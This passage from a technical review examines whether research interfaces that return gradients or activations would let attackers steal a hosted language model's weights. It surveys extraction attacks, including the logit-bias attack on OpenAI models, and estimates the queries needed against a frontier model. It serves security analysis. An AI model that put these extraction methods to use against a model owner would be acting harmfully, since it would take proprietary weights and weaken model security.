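A hosted language model is also much deeper than VGG-11, and it in effect chooses among tens of thousands of classes for every token. The *EMGAN* paper lists among the attack's limitations that it works less well when the server has many layers or the task has many classes. Recovering the server's probabilities by trying each label in turn took ten queries per image on CIFAR-10. With GPT-2's list of tokens, it could take about 50,000 queries for one position in a text. A researcher whose interface returns the probabilities directly wouldn't need to try each label.

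These experiments don't measure the risk that most concerns the owner of a hosted model. Li and colleagues gave their attacker gradients instead of predictions, whereas a research interface would provide both, to someone who could already attempt ordinary extraction. The closest available comparison is between EMGAN and the early version of Train-ME, where the benefit of gradients shrank to about one point once the attacker had 200 labelled photographs. A researcher can label any amount of text by querying the hosted model, so gradients might add little to a copy trained this way. They might add much more for an attacker who wants the exact weights, which none of these image experiments tried to recover.

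## How much do gradients reveal about weights, and does that scale to frontier models?

In the simplest kind of network, a single gradient reveals every weight. If the output is 2 times the first input minus 3 times the second, the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is (2, −3) at every input, and those are the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended this to networks with a hidden layer in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They had in mind companies that explain a model's decision by showing which inputs affected it most, often by publishing gradients.

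### Recovering a network with one hidden layer

The theorem covers networks with *h* hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input *x* by its own vector of weights *A* and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight *w* and adds them up:

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

The attacker can choose any input and request the output and its gradient with respect to that input. With high probability, about *h* log *h* such queries are enough to build a network that computes exactly the same function.

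Suppose a network has two units, whose weighted vectors (*w* times *A*) are (2, 0) and (0, −3). The first unit is on when x₁ is positive, and the second is on when x₂ is positive. The gradient is the sum of the weighted vectors of the units that are on.

| | x₂ positive | x₂ negative |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ positive | (2, −3) | (2, 0) |
| x₁ negative | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

The gradient is constant within each of the four regions and changes only at a boundary where a unit switches on or off, so the attacker looks for those boundaries.

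1. It requests gradients at two points on a random line, say (−1, 3) and (3, −1), and gets (0, −3) and (2, 0). They differ, so the line crosses at least one boundary between them.
2. It tries the midpoint, (1, 1), and gets (2, −3). This differs from both ends, so there is a boundary in each half. In larger networks the attacker keeps halving until two points are so close together that there is probably only one boundary between them.
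3. It subtracts neighbouring gradients. The first half gives (2, −3) − (0, −3) = (2, 0), and the second gives (2, 0) − (2, −3) = (0, 3).
4. It uses outputs to fix the signs. The second vector came out as (0, 3) instead of (0, −3) because the line crossed that boundary from on to off. The output is −3 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, −1), so the second unit is on when x₂ is positive and its vector is (0, −3). Outputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) confirm the first vector in the same way.

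With *h* units, the last step takes 2*h* outputs and some linear algebra. The logarithm comes from the halving, because more units put the boundaries closer together and separating them takes more halvings. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 hidden units would take about 10,000 queries.

Input size doesn't affect this count, because a longer input adds weights to each unit but lengthens each gradient by the same amount. An attacker without gradients can estimate them by changing one input number at a time and watching the output, which takes about *d* times as many queries for an input of *d* numbers.

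The theorem also requires that no unit's vector be a linear combination of the others, so the hidden layer can't have more units than the input has numbers. The fully connected parts of a transformer usually don't meet this condition, because their hidden layers are wider than their inputs.

### How many queries gradients save

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used ordinary training instead of the algorithm. They trained one copy to match only the original's outputs and another to match both its outputs and its gradients.

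On MNIST, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 output queries. With the larger networks VGG-11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy by only a factor of ten.

Much of the saving in queries comes from gradients being longer than outputs. A gradient for an MNIST picture has at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, while an output has ten, so ten gradients contain nearly as many numbers as a thousand outputs. A CIFAR-10 gradient has at least 3,072 numbers, so a tenfold saving on VGG-11 means that each number in a gradient helped the attacker much less than each number in an output.

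Gradients helped more when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as input, ten gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST convolutional network that was 84% accurate, while 10,000 output queries produced one that was 71% accurate. Gradients helped less when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture. They barely helped a ResNet-18 trained to copy VGG-11, but a VGG-11 trained to copy ResNet-18 still needed only a tenth as many queries with gradients as without them.

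Milli and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which makes explanations less noisy by averaging gradients over many slightly altered versions of an input. It gave almost no protection against copying the model, because an average of gradients is still a combination of the same weight vectors.

*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use model explanations, describes MEGEX, an attack that trains a copy of a model on made-up inputs because the attacker has no data. Such attacks normally estimate the original model's gradients from many predictions, but MEGEX takes them directly from the explanations. Like the attacks on split federated learning, these attacks aim to produce a copy that behaves well, not to recover the exact weights.

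### Deeper ReLU networks

Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to even one more layer. Part of the difficulty is that an input gradient combines the effects of all the layers. *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation* (Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang, 2020) shows what such gradients reveal about the first layer. At any depth, every input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the first layer's weight matrix, so enough gradients show which input directions the network responds to.

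They proved that an attacker can find at least half of those directions in a deep ReLU network, under mild conditions on the weights. In experiments on reasonably wide networks, including ones trained on MNIST, they found all the directions. An attacker can use the directions to add heavy noise to a picture without changing the network's answer. But the directions don't identify the individual weights. In the two-unit example, an attacker would learn only that both inputs matter.

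Another line of work, cryptanalytic extraction, does recover individual weights from deeper ReLU networks by searching for the boundaries layer by layer. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, cite one such attack on a network with 1.2 million weights. Attackers who see only the final label are limited to much smaller networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete attacks on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs.

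Most of these attacks need very precise replies. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically assume 64-bit numbers and small or simple networks, so it rules them out for its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks that compute with 16-bit numbers.

Extra access doesn't always let an attack recover deep layers. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack privileged access to gradients, hidden activations and even the victim model's weights, presumably to test its individual steps. On their largest artificial network, it still recovered none of the ReLU units in the deepest hidden layer. It recovered between 51 and 57 when the network used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. A ReLU unit that is off outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so an attacker can easily miss it. This is a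 failure of one search method, and another might do better with the same access.

### Three kinds of gradient

A research interface could return gradients with respect to the input, the activations or the weights, and these contain different information. In the worked example from split learning, the weights are 3 and 0.5, the activation is 6, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −4.

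| Gradient with respect to | Calculation | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| The input | −4 × 0.5 × 3 = −6 | The weights of both layers, multiplied together |
| The activation | −4 × 0.5 = −2 | The weights after that point |
| The second layer's weight | −4 × 6 = −24 | The activation entering the layer and the gradient at its output |

The attacker knows the output and the label, so it can calculate the −4. Dividing −2 by −4 gives the second weight, 0.5, and dividing −6 by −2 gives the first, 3. A real layer has many weights, so the attacker needs many pairs of gradients, one measured just before the layer's multiplication and one just after. With as many independent pairs as the layer has outputs, the attacker can solve for all the weights using ordinary algebra. The same method works with activations measured on both sides of the multiplication. An interface that returned exact values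 at every such point would in principle reveal the weights, however many layers the model had.

An interface that returned gradients at only one layer would reveal far less, because those gradients would combine the effects of all the later layers. Nobody has published a general way to separate these effects in a deep transformer.

For a single token, the gradient with respect to each weight in a layer's matrix is the product of one activation and one gradient at the layer's output. The weight isn't a factor in that product and affects it only indirectly, through the output. These gradients also contain less information than their number suggests. A matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has about 268 million weights and as many gradients, but for a single token they can all be rebuilt from 16,384 activations and 16,384 output gradients, or 32,768 numbers in total.

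The same fact also means that anyone who sees the table for one token can factor it and recover the activations entering the layer, up to a common scale. An owner who withheld activations but returned weight gradients for single tokens would still release most of what it meant to hide. Summing the gradients over many tokens before returning them makes the factors harder to separate.

### Counting the vectors

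Suppose that a frontier model has a trillion (10¹²) weights and that its interface returns vectors of 16,384 numbers. Developers of closed models rarely publish these figures. If each number determined a different weight, an attacker would need 10¹² ÷ 16,384, or about 61 million, vectors.

At two bytes per number, that comes to two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A language model produces a vector for every token, so about 6,100 texts of 10,000 tokens each would yield 61 million vectors from a single layer. A request limit would have to be quite strict to keep an attacker below that minimum.

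An attacker might also need fewer vectors than this floor suggests. If the owner stores each weight in 8 bits and the interface returns 32-bit numbers, one returned number could in principle contain four weights, which would lower the floor to about 15 million vectors. An attacker who starts from a closely related open model, or who wants a useful copy rather than an exact one, might need even fewer.

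But collecting 61 million vectors wouldn't be enough for an attack, because the vectors may repeat the same information. The two-unit network has four unknown numbers, and two gradients supply four numbers. If both gradients come from the region where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, however, they are both (2, 0), and the attacker learns nothing about the second unit. Vectors from a large model could overlap in more complicated ways.

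Even with enough independent vectors, the attacker would have to solve for a trillion unknowns in equations that multiply weights from different layers together. Those equations could determine the weights and still be impractical to solve. For a network with one hidden layer, Milli and colleagues' algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible number of queries. No published result shows whether anyone could solve the corresponding equations for a deep transformer from gradients at one layer.

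### What researchers have taken from production models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about production models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two of its models without using gradients or activations. This layer turns the model's last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

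The attack works because the last activation has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Suppose the activation is a single number and the final layer multiplies it by 1, 2 and −1 to score three tokens. One prompt produces the scores (3, 6, −3) and another produces (5, 10, −5). Both are multiples of (1, 2, −1), so the attacker learns that the activation has one number and that the final layer's weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −1. In a real model, the attacker collects score lists until each new one is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists equals the model's width, which is how many numbers the last activation has.

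The commercial interfaces returned log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, but they also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues used the two together to work out the full list of scores.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
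| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths. The researchers didn't extract the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure.

The team notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack.

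The attack recovers only the final layer, which is a small part of the model. In the trillion-weight model, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would have about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the total. The attacker also recovers those weights only up to an unknown mixing of the layer's inputs, much like the rotations that can hide a split-learning client's data. An interface that also returned the last activation would remove that uncertainty, because the attacker would have both the layer's inputs and its outputs.

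Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because the method depends on the final layer being linear and the operations before it are nonlinear. In their survey of attacks on language models, Zhao and colleagues also judged it impractical to recover all the weights of models with billions of them.

Carlini and colleagues also explained why the exact attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to production language models. These models take tokens, which an attacker can't change by small amounts. They use activations other than ReLU and contain components, such as attention, that the attacks can't handle. They are also much larger than any network extracted so far, and their outputs have limited precision.

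Some of these obstacles depend on the interface. A researcher who can replace an activation can change it by any small amount, and one who receives gradients doesn't have to estimate them from rounded outputs. The model's size and architecture remain obstacles whatever the interface returns.

### Recovering single parts of a transformer

Two papers from August 2026 describe attacks on the feed-forward blocks of transformers, the fully connected parts that contain a large fraction of the weights. Both assume that the attacker can send any vector directly into one block and read the vector that comes out. A research interface that let users edit a block's input and read its output would provide this access.

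These blocks use smooth activations, so there are no sharp boundaries to search for. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) instead measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the input changes. Each hidden unit adds its own pattern to the curvature. The pattern depends only on the direction of the unit's weight vector, but its size differs between the block's outputs. The attack separates the patterns and finds the directions by comparing 16 different mixtures of those outputs.

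Hasan and Vassilev tested small image transformers with 64 inputs and 128 hidden units per block. Using 8,193 queries, they recovered 86.7% of the weight directions with a similarity of at least 0.90 (1 is a perfect match) in models with GELU activations, and 91.1% in models with SiLU. They then used further queries to fit the block's remaining weights and put the reconstructed block back into the model, which gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images.

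This method estimates curvature from small differences between outputs, so it magnifies small errors. With a step of 0.01, the attacker divides by 0.0001, so a rounding error of 0.001 becomes an error of about 10. Rounding the outputs or adding noise to them reduced recovery at first, but using a larger step brought the average similarity back above 0.90.

Returned gradients would help here because the attacker would divide by the step only once, which turns the same rounding error into an error of about 0.1. The attacker would also need fewer queries, since each gradient covers every input at once. For a block with 16,384 inputs, Hasan and Vassilev's formula gives about 537 million output queries. Gradients for 16 mixtures of the outputs would take about 524,000 queries, if 16 were still enough at that size. The attacker would then have to separate the patterns of tens of thousands of hidden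 units, which nobody has shown to work at that scale.

Shi and Fu studied the gated blocks used in many current language models, in which each hidden unit multiplies two results together. They tested blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma, whose published weights let them check their answers. With high-precision arithmetic, they recovered parts of six Qwen blocks with 1,024 inputs and 128 outputs each. On new inputs, the typical error was below 0.001%. With the lower-precision arithmetic that models use in practice, the typical error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of those attempts reproduced every stored weight.

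Research on recovering the weights of attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, has so far produced mainly theoretical results. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with a single attention head, one independent unit of attention, that accepts arbitrary vectors as tokens and outputs one number. An attacker can recover this model's weights exactly from about *d*² outputs, where *d* is the length of each vector.

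With several attention heads, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs for every input, so no number of queries can identify the original set. Any of those sets would be enough for a thief who only wants a working model. A follow-up, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), studies exact recovery for several heads.

All of these attacks start with direct access to the part they recover. Shi and Fu write that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved". An error of a few per cent may be tolerable in one block, but errors could build up in a model copied one block at a time, because its activations would pass through dozens of copied blocks. Neither paper tested a model in which every block was a copy.
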